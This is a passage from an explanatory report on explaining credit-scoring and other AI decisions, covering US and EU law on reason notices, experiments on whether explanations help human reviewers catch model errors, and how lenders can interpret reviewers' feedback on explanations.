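The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. It also gives applicants a right to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or gives them worse terms. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's notice of the decision to state the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official interpretations of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

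This is a duty of faithfulness, like the European one, but it requires less detail. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it could write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It doesn't have to offer a counterfactual either, so the applicant learns that debt and postcode counted against them, but not that a debt of 6 would have been low enough.

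Like any attribution, a short list of reasons depends on the reference person. If the refused applicant is compared with someone who has no income and no debt, the reasons are debt and then the postcode. If the comparison is with the lender's typical customer, the reasons are the postcode, debt and income. The official interpretations allow a lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed, or to use another method that gives similar results. The second list is therefore safer, because the first leaves out the applicant's below-average income.

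The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It also stated that lenders can't defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own model. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

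The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed a clear public statement of how the regulator read the rules, including the warning about approximate explanations, and suggested that the regulator had other priorities. The rules stayed the same, because the circular had only interpreted ECOA and Regulation B. Neither makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify its reasons still can't write an accurate notice.

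The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective 21 July 2026, amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the provisions on refusal notices.

Disparate impact is the form of discrimination that matters for models. It occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as a postcode flag, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Regulators look for it by comparing outcomes across many applications. The CFPB will no longer use such analyses under ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with the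 CFPB's reading of ECOA. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that adopted the postcode flag to keep a minority out would still break the law.

### Do these laws correct the system or only the case?

Of the three regimes, the GDPR is the clearest example of a law that protects the individual case better than it corrects the system. A person can obtain a faithful explanation, put their side to a human and have the decision reversed, but the model stays the same unless an authority intervenes.

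US law fits the claim less well because it also does little for individual cases. According to the circular, applicants can use the reasons to improve their credit standing, or to point out a mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. ECOA gives them no right to human review. Until July 2026, its strongest tool against a flawed model was arguably disparate impact analysis, which examines the lending criterion itself, and the obvious remedy is to change that criterion. The 2026 rule moved US law closer to the claim by weakening protection against faulty systems, without improving protection for applicants.

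A duty to explain can also affect the system before anyone applies for a loan. If the circular's reading of ECOA is correct, a lender can't use a model, however accurate, unless it can identify the reasons for the model's decisions. The circular also quotes a court's view that knowing they must explain their decisions will discourage creditors from discriminating. If so, the duty to give reasons has a larger effect than a single letter to an applicant would suggest. The argument is good, but the circular supports it with court opinions and a Senate report from the 1970s, not with measurements of how lenders behaved.

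The AI Act is the clearest exception to the claim, at least as written. Articles 9, 20 and 72 are about the system, and the affected person's right in Article 86 is only a minor part of the Act. But the duty to correct a faulty credit model doesn't start until December 2027. For now, European borrowers rely mainly on the GDPR, so the claim is more accurate about how the law currently operates than about what the legislation says.

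A recent change to European law already makes it easier to check the system for bias. To find out whether the postcode flag is a proxy for ethnicity, an analyst usually needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially restricts. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows providers and deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article came into force on 27 July 2026, six days after the US rule on disparate impact took effect. It permits lenders to look for bias but expressly does not oblige deployers to do so.

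Article 111(2) gives older systems a grace period, but the law firm Cooley notes that a significant design change after the compliance date brings them under the full set of duties. From December 2027, a lender that keeps its old, faulty formula can stay outside the high-risk rules, while one that redesigns the formula to remove the fault may have to comply with all of them.

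## Do reviewers decide better when they see explanations?

The AI Act will require that the people who oversee a credit model can override its output. In the loan example, a pattern of overrides also led the analyst to the postcode flag. Such a pattern is informative only if officers reject the model's bad outputs more often than its good ones. Explanations are meant to help them do this, and researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether they do.

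### Why agreement is a poor measure

Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 80 of 100 loan applications and the wrong answer on 20. Three officers review all 100, and each of them agrees with the model 80 times:

| Officer | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
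|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 12.5% | 50% | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 25% | 100% | 60 |

Each of the three officers overrides the model 20 times, so the lender can't tell them apart by counting overrides. Officer A catches every error. Officer B does no better than the model alone. Officer C's overrides all replace right answers with wrong ones, so an analyst who used them as feedback would change the model where it was right.

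Some experiments can't show whether reviewers are assessing the AI's advice or just accepting it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports improved accuracy, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a participant could get a perfect score by accepting all of it.

Measuring reliance also requires knowing the right answer, which is a problem for predictions. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower later repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately for the loan that was repaid and over-relied on it for the other. They would instead judge the officer's strategy by whether the model or the officer was more likely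 to be right, given what the officer knew at the time. A lender that does this has to assess its officers over many cases.

Reviewers can also spot an error without knowing the right answer. In another of their examples, two people sort images into 1,000 classes with a model that is right only 10% of the time, and both always know when it is right. The first, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with the model (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). The second, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both reject only the wrong outputs, but half of the second person's replacements are wrong, so an engineer could trust that person's rejections but not the corrections.

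### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

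Explanations made no significant difference. People and AI together fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and the uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than the gap between them. Some explanations could help while others do harm, and an average would not show it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

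It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One study in the review used the same set-up for three tasks, with an equally accurate AI for each. Two of the tasks show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
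|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why the bird experts gained from the AI's advice and the review readers wasted some of it.

These experiments mostly predate modern language models. A newer review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI only. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by a similar margin (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

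This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This is the clearest sign in the newer evidence that explanations may help, but the paper describes this analysis as exploratory. It didn't correct for the number of factors tested, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The comparison with people alone also can't show whether people judged the AI's advice well or just followed it. If the AI is better than the person, any explanation that makes the person agree with it more often will raise the score, even if the person also agrees more often when the AI is wrong.

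### Clinicians with a biased model

Reviewers matter most when the model is wrong. In a 2023 randomised study in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them about three possible causes. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

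The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician looking at them could see that something was wrong.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps could therefore undo more than half of the loss, but a hospital would be unwise to count on it. When clinicians follow a biased model, they also don't produce the overrides that would reveal its bias.

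The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap explaining it. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

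### Fraud analysts at work

Two studies of fraud detection came closer to real working conditions. An online retailer's model scored each order for its risk of fraud, and professional analysts reviewed the orders that the model was unsure about. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts real past orders, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were 62% accurate with the order data alone and 51% accurate, about the same as guessing, when they also saw the model's score. Adding feature attributions raised their accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but none of the attribution methods differed significantly from the score alone.

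In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts and made it more realistic. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, allowed analysts to pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, and measured lost revenue. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

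| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| … and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| … and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| … and random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
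| … and irrelevant inputs | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

None of the three attribution methods, SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, significantly changed the analysts' accuracy or the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and together they made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but they decided about as well as with real ones. Real explanations mainly affected how the analysts felt. For example, they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

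The accuracy figures can also mislead. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order would catch no fraud but would still be about 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

Only three analysts took part, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. The two studies had conflicting results on whether the score itself helps, but neither found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to it.

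### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that policies requiring human oversight may do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his charge that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, an agency can still justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that an official will check each decision, then blame the official when the algorithm causes harm. If the agency would not have used the algorithm without the policy, the policy has left the public worse off.

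The study of biased models supports the first step of this argument. The 2024 review found that people tended to make a model's decisions worse when the model outperformed them. This makes the argument more troubling, because agencies have the best reason to buy a model when it outperforms their staff.

The evidence doesn't justify removing reviewers everywhere, though. People improved on the AI's results where they were better than the AI at the task. Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy, while an organisation may want a reviewer mainly to prevent rare but very serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this as a reason for having one. Green's argument is most convincing as a demand for proof. A lender that cites its officers as a safeguard should be able to say how many errors they catch, and it could find out by adding files with known errors to their queue.

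### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task, so participants had little reason to use them.

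Suppose an officer considers a mistake as bad as 10 minutes of extra work, and the model is wrong in 20% of cases. A check that always finds the error is worth at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of the officer's time. If going through the file takes 5 minutes, the officer will accept the output unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 4 minutes won't change that, but one that cuts it to 1 minute makes checking worthwhile. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, a check is worth only 12 seconds. As models improve, explanations therefore have to be much quicker to check. The same applies when people approve an AI agent's plans all day.

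The researchers tested their account on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy without help. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares). It made no difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected it to help. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to read, such as a drawn path instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

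Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They listed 29 tests from earlier research. People with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone in all five tests where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

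The pattern is striking but rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were known. The maze experiments also gave explanations an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, such as a path through a wall. Attributions for a loan or a fraud score contain no such obvious sign of an error.

### Wrong reasons and wrong answers

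The biased model's heatmaps contained a visible flaw, but they still didn't help much. One likely cause is that the clinicians had to understand what a heatmap means before they could see anything wrong with it, as Jabbour points out. But even a clinician who understood the heatmap would have learned only that the model had a bad reason for its answer. The answer could still be right, since a patient over 80 may well have pneumonia. The clinician would still have to make the diagnosis from scratch, after seeing the model's answer.

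Fok and Weld point out that a model can be right for the wrong reason, or wrong for a reason that sounds good. Explanations help with verification when they let the reviewer check the answer itself. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise isn't enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

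Loan officers can verify only part of what a loan decision depends on. If an applicant's income is recorded as 400 instead of 40, an explanation that points to the income helps the officer catch the error quickly. But the officer can't verify from the file that the applicant will repay. Explanations should therefore help officers catch errors in the data more than errors in the prediction, and they should help most when the officer has relevant information that the model lacks.

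Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, whether an explanation can be checked matters more than whether it is faithful. An officer who confirms an income against a payslip can rely on the payslip, whatever the model did with the number. The warning by Herrewijnen and colleagues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation concerns a different kind of action, such as changing the model, for which an engineer needs to know what the model really used. The bone-density heatmaps were of little use to a clinician with one patient, but a hundred of them side by side could show an engineer what was wrong with the model.

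### Making reviewers think first

An interface can be designed to keep reviewers from accepting outputs without thinking, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. The system can make reviewers wait before it shows them the explanation, or present evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants also followed the AI less often when it was right. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an officer accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. If forcing changes these numbers to 72 and 8, the officer catches four more errors but makes four new ones, and the total is still 80. The lender gains only if the errors caught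 would have cost more than the new ones. The officer also takes longer over each case.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the marks that a language model had given to 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were about how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

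Dividing the work between AI and people is one way to concentrate reviewers' effort. In an image-sorting experiment from the 2024 review, a model sorted the images for which its confidence was higher than its prediction of a person's confidence, and people sorted the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. The 2026 review also found better results in experiments with some division of labour, though this finding is as exploratory as the one about explanations.

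This arrangement has a serious drawback for a lender that depends on overrides as feedback. If the model was highly confident but wrong in refusing applicants from flagged postcodes, no officer would see their files or be able to override the refusals.

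## What does a person's feedback on an explanation mean?

Even when an officer does see a refusal and objects to it, the lender has to work out what the objection means. Suppose the officer opens the refused applicant's file, sees the contribution of −0.8 next to the postcode, and marks it as wrong. The officer could mean at least four things:

| Reading | What the officer may know or believe | Repair |
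|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The applicant doesn't live in a flagged district | Correct the record and score the application again |
| This decision is wrong | The applicant has a clean record on earlier debts, which the model doesn't take into account | Override the refusal and leave the model alone |
| The factor should never count | A lender shouldn't hold an address against anyone | Change the model |
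| The explanation misreports the model | Identical applicants get the same score with and without the flag | Fix the method that produces the explanations |

The wrong repair can make the system worse or leave the problem in place. If the applicant's record contains a mistake, removing the postcode flag from the formula discards a factor that may predict repayment well for everyone else. If the officer objects to judging people by their address, reversing only this refusal leaves other applicants subject to the same practice. If the model relied on the recent move but the explanation cited the postcode, removing the flag changes nobody's score.

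The lender can check two of these readings without asking the officer. A clerk can compare the applicant's address with the list of flagged districts. An engineer can run the model again with the flag set to 0, and if the score rises from −0.7 to 0.1, the explanation was right about the postcode. In *Talking Back*, a paper on how people can explain their judgements to AI systems, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) skip the engineer's check and presume that explanations match the model. They therefore take an expert's rejection to mean that the output may be right but the reason is not. Rudin's example of an imitation model that uses different inputs from the original shows why a lender shouldn't presume this.

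An objection can also rest on a misreading. Compared with the lender's typical customer, the refused applicant lost more points for the postcode (−0.8) than for debt (−0.5). An officer might conclude that the model generally gives more weight to postcodes than to debt, but an applicant who owed 60 would lose 2.5 points for that debt. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes people drawing this kind of conclusion about the whole model from one case. One participant also assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the important ones, and still did after reading a different explanation that covered importance. The paper concludes that a second explanation is not enough. The system first has to tell people what the original explanation can't show.

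### Treating an objection as evidence

Suppose the lender has ruled out bad data and a faulty explanation but doesn't know whether the officer objects to this decision or to the factor itself. From experience, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first possibility and 0.4 to the second.

Now the officer makes the same objection to an approved application, from someone in a flagged district who earns 60, owes 20 and scores 0.1. An officer who cares only about the result of each case has little reason to object to the postcode here, so the lender puts the chance of an objection at 0.05. An officer who thinks postcodes should never count might object half the time, a chance of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

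(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.23 ≈ 0.87

The probability that the officer objects to the factor itself has risen from 0.4 to 0.87. The lender would have learned much less from an objection to a refused application, because both kinds of officer might well make one. Comments on approved applications can be the most informative, though lenders may be tempted to ignore them because nobody is complaining about the outcome.

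Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a general way to calculate such chances. They study robots that have to learn what people want, which they represent as a reward, a number for how good each course of action is. Their main idea is that all feedback is a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. The robot can infer that this person prefers it to stand still than to carry on with what it was doing. The probability that a person chooses option c is

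P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option leads to, and the sum runs over all available options. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the best one.

In the loan example, the officer can object or stay silent. Suppose that, for an officer who cares only about results, objecting to an approved application is 3 units worse than silence because it wastes time. For an officer who opposes the factor, the two are equally good. With β = 1, the formula gives the first officer about a 0.05 chance of objecting and the second exactly 0.5, the figures used above. If the officer is distracted and β is only 0.5, the 0.05 becomes 0.18 and the final probability drops from 0.87 to 0.65. If β is 0, the officer clicks at random and the lender learns nothing. These rewards are invented. A real lender would do better to ask a sample of officers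 what they meant and calculate the chances from their answers.

Thinking of feedback as a choice is useful even without calculations. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Similarly, if an officer writes "Don't count the postcode", a model that penalises recent moves instead of flagged postcodes follows the instruction literally but hardly does what the officer wanted. Jeon and colleagues also cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. An officer who expected a lot from a new version of the model might therefore reject explanations that they used to accept.

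The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence of what they mean. An officer who could have overridden a refusal but instead writes to the people who maintain the model is probably concerned about more than one case. But this inference fails if the officer didn't know about the override button. Jeon and colleagues warn that hidden options are risky for this reason, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand. If the lender's software won't close a file until the officer picks a reason, the officer may pick "postcode" only because it is the first item on the menu.

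A well-chosen question can remove much of this guesswork. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robotics, where a single correction to a robot's movement changes many things at once. Instead, the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only that object can explain the person's preference. Similarly, a lender could show the officer two applications that differ only in the postcode flag and ask whether the outcomes should differ. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that names the feature it is uncertain about, such as a laptop in its way, before it asks for a demonstration. People then don't have to diagnose the problem themselves.

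### How the explanation influences the answer

An explanation can change the feedback it is meant to elicit. *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people were randomly assigned to give feedback on an image classifier's predictions with or without explanations. Those who saw explanations engaged more, and their feedback resembled the AI's reasoning more closely. The explanations may have reminded them of good reasons they would otherwise have left out. They may also have replaced people's own reasons, in which case some of the feedback merely repeated the model's reasoning.

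*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan et al., 2020) reports two experiments, with 180 people each, on what such feedback does to a model. The model sorted emails into hockey and baseball, with 76.5% accuracy in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. The researchers also varied the feedback: a third of the participants gave none, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words that should matter.

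With the weaker model, 28% of the words named by people who had seen an explanation matched the model's own, compared with 21% for people who hadn't. With the stronger model, the figures were 52% and 40%. The researchers then applied the feedback to the models. The named words raised the weaker model's accuracy to 86.2%, and the corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. Whether people had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points.

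The pull towards the model's words therefore didn't measurably reduce accuracy. But the task was easy, and participants mislabelled only 1% of the emails. Officers can't recognise a good borrower as easily as an email about hockey, so they may rely more on the reasons they see. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model uses the right reasons.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, studied what happens when the explanation is wrong. They showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box marking the area a fictitious classifier had supposedly used to find a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first of two experiments, their final boxes covered an average of 80% of the face when the original box was right and 69% when it was wrong.

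Much of this gap may come from the task, because confirming a correct box is easier than finding a blurred face. Half of the misplaced boxes covered a quarter of the face and the others missed it, so even perfect corrections would have overlapped the misplaced boxes by 12.5% on average. Participants' corrections overlapped them by 18%, so the misplaced boxes pulled people at most slightly towards the wrong answer. The study mainly tested whether the order of right and wrong explanations distorts feedback, and the effects on feedback quality were small and inconsistent. Lenders probably have more important concerns than the order in which officers see their files.

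Wrong explanations may do more harm over time. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, found that incorrect explanations led people to adopt flawed reasoning strategies, which hindered them in the task. The researchers looked especially at cases where the AI's advice was correct, because people then can't use a wrong answer to spot the faulty explanation. Similarly, an officer who has read hundreds of explanations that give the postcode as the reason may start to believe that postcodes really do indicate risk, and stop objecting.

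### Silence and changing impressions

If nobody marks an explanation as wrong, it may be because nobody read it carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations.

People may also stay silent because they expect the model to correct itself. In their first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email the model had already mislabeled and asked how it would label that email now. Of those who had been unable to give feedback, 53% thought it would label the email correctly. Some believed that such programs improve with use. An officer who believes this has little reason to report a fault, so the lender should tell its officers that the model won't change unless someone changes it.

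Being able to give feedback affects how people feel about the model. With the weaker model, explanations made participants more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. With the stronger model, participants who had to name the important words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than those who were given neither the task nor an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore recommend that designers offer explanations together with a way to give detailed feedback.

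Correcting a model may also change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, conclude that people trust a system less, and think it less accurate, after correcting objective errors, but not after giving more subjective feedback. They ran three experiments in which the system was always right 80% of the time and never really learned from the feedback:

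| Task | People | Effect of more detailed feedback | Estimated accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes around faces | 107 | A more negative view of how the system had changed, but no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy | Fell |
| Choose the words that best show a text's topic | 144 | None found | Rose |
| The same, with the order of texts varied | 94 | None found | Rose |

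The face experiment only partly supports the conclusion. Its effect on estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the drop in trust comes from the team's 2020 study, which also supplied some of this experiment's data. Subjectivity also wasn't the only difference between the tasks. The highlighted words gave a reason for the prediction, while a box around a face is practically the prediction. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for subjectivity directly, so their account is plausible but unproven.

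The drift in people's estimates is better established. Participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, though neither had changed. If officers tell the lender that its model has got worse, the lender should check the records before changing anything. An objection to a specific factor in one file is more useful because the lender can test it.

### Forms, rules and arguments

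A feedback form can ask directly what the lender would otherwise have to infer. Dix and colleagues list many ways in which people can give a system their reasons, from star ratings to free text. Each one loses something:

| Form of feedback | Example from the loan officer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs down | Which of the four readings applies |
| Reason tag | "Should never count" | Any reason missing from the menu |
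| Corrected weight | Postcode from −0.8 to 0 | Whether the change should apply to other applicants |
| Rule | Approve if debt is at most half of income | Exceptions, and facts that the model has no input for |
| Free text | "The district has changed since those defaults" | An agreed meaning that a program can count or apply |

A sensible form for the lender would have the officer confirm or reverse the refusal, tag the reason with one of the four readings, and enter the right value or the factor to remove. The form should also ask which other applicants the correction applies to, because a good reason in one case may not be a rule for every case. In an example from Dix and colleagues, an employer prefers one candidate for having a PhD and many publications, and another for industrial experience and grant income.

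Combining the fields also exposes contradictions. Suppose the officer agrees with the refusal but sets the postcode's contribution to 0. The remaining contributions add up to 0.1, which would mean approval. To keep the refusal, the officer has to say what else should have counted against the applicant. The form can prompt the officer for this while the file is still open.

Giving more detailed feedback takes people more effort, though. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which greater control increased people's mental load and reduced their engagement. A menu, like an explanation, can also suggest answers people wouldn't have thought of themselves, so it needs an "other" option with space for a comment.

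Argument-based exchanges use challenges to clarify what a person means. Dix and colleagues describe a system called Frank that responds when a person's answers seem to conflict. Such a system might detect that a loan officer had approved one applicant and refused another with almost the same figures. It would prompt the officer to explain the difference and show both files. If the officer answered that the approved applicant had less debt, the system could search for a third file that didn't fit this answer. The officer would then have to add another reason or change one of the decisions.

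This can bring out reasons that aren't on any menu, but it focuses on differences between the applicants. If the officer relied on an applicant's steady job and both applicants have one, it may never come up. The process is also slow, and an officer might withdraw a justified objection just to end the argument. Dix and colleagues mention a chatbot that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence against the theories. Such persuasion is welcome when the system is right, but a lender that wants to find its model's faults has reason to be careful with it.

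Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, propose a more formal exchange, where explanations and feedback are both if-then rules. They draw on belief revision, a branch of logic about how to accept new information while giving up as few existing beliefs as possible. The officer can see which rule conflicts with the objection, and the lender can set out in advance how it will resolve such conflicts.

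The rules can use only the model's own inputs. An officer couldn't write a rule about a clean record on earlier debts, for example, because the loan model has no such input. The feedback also changes only the logical description of the model, not the model itself, so the two can come to give different answers. To measure this gap, Rago and Martinez take the known cases that a rule covers and calculate the share in which the model gives the same answer as the rule. If a rule covers 50 past applications and the model gives the same answer on 40 of them, the share is 0.8. They suggest that such measures could indicate when to retrain the model, which requires separate methods for turning corrections into training.

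### When reviewers disagree

Rago and Martinez propose weighting feedback according to the system's stage of development. While a developer is still debugging a model, feedback overrides what the system already contains. When a group of experts refines the model before release, their feedback and the existing knowledge have equal weight, and either can be revised. Once the model is in wide commercial use, existing knowledge takes priority, and users mainly fill in gaps. This last policy protects a working system from careless or malicious comments, but it would also keep the postcode flag in place when officers are right to object to it.

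Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because it can produce a model that neither side wants. Suppose half of the officers trust the postcode flag and want to keep its weight at −0.8, while the other half oppose it and want the weight at 0. An average of −0.4 gives the refused applicant a score of −0.3, so the lender still refuses the loan partly because of the postcode.

Counting objections is also less informative than it seems. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that all the feedback reflects the same wishes and is otherwise independent. This is reasonable for one officer. If the officer in the earlier example objected to a second approved application, the probability that they opposed the factor itself would rise from 0.87 to 0.99. But different officers may want different things, and Jeon and colleagues consider it an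 open problem how to combine several parties' preferences ethically. Officers who have all read the same explanation also aren't independent, because it may have influenced them all in the same way. The lender could ask some of them for their own reasons before showing them the model's explanation.

It also helps to look at who disagrees and about which cases. Dix and colleagues note that people differ in expertise, so a system may have to treat some explanations as fact and others only as advice. If all the objections come from officers who handle one district, they may know something about it that isn't in the lender's data. If officers disagree mainly on borderline files, those cases may just be hard. In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy images but 62% in difficult ones.

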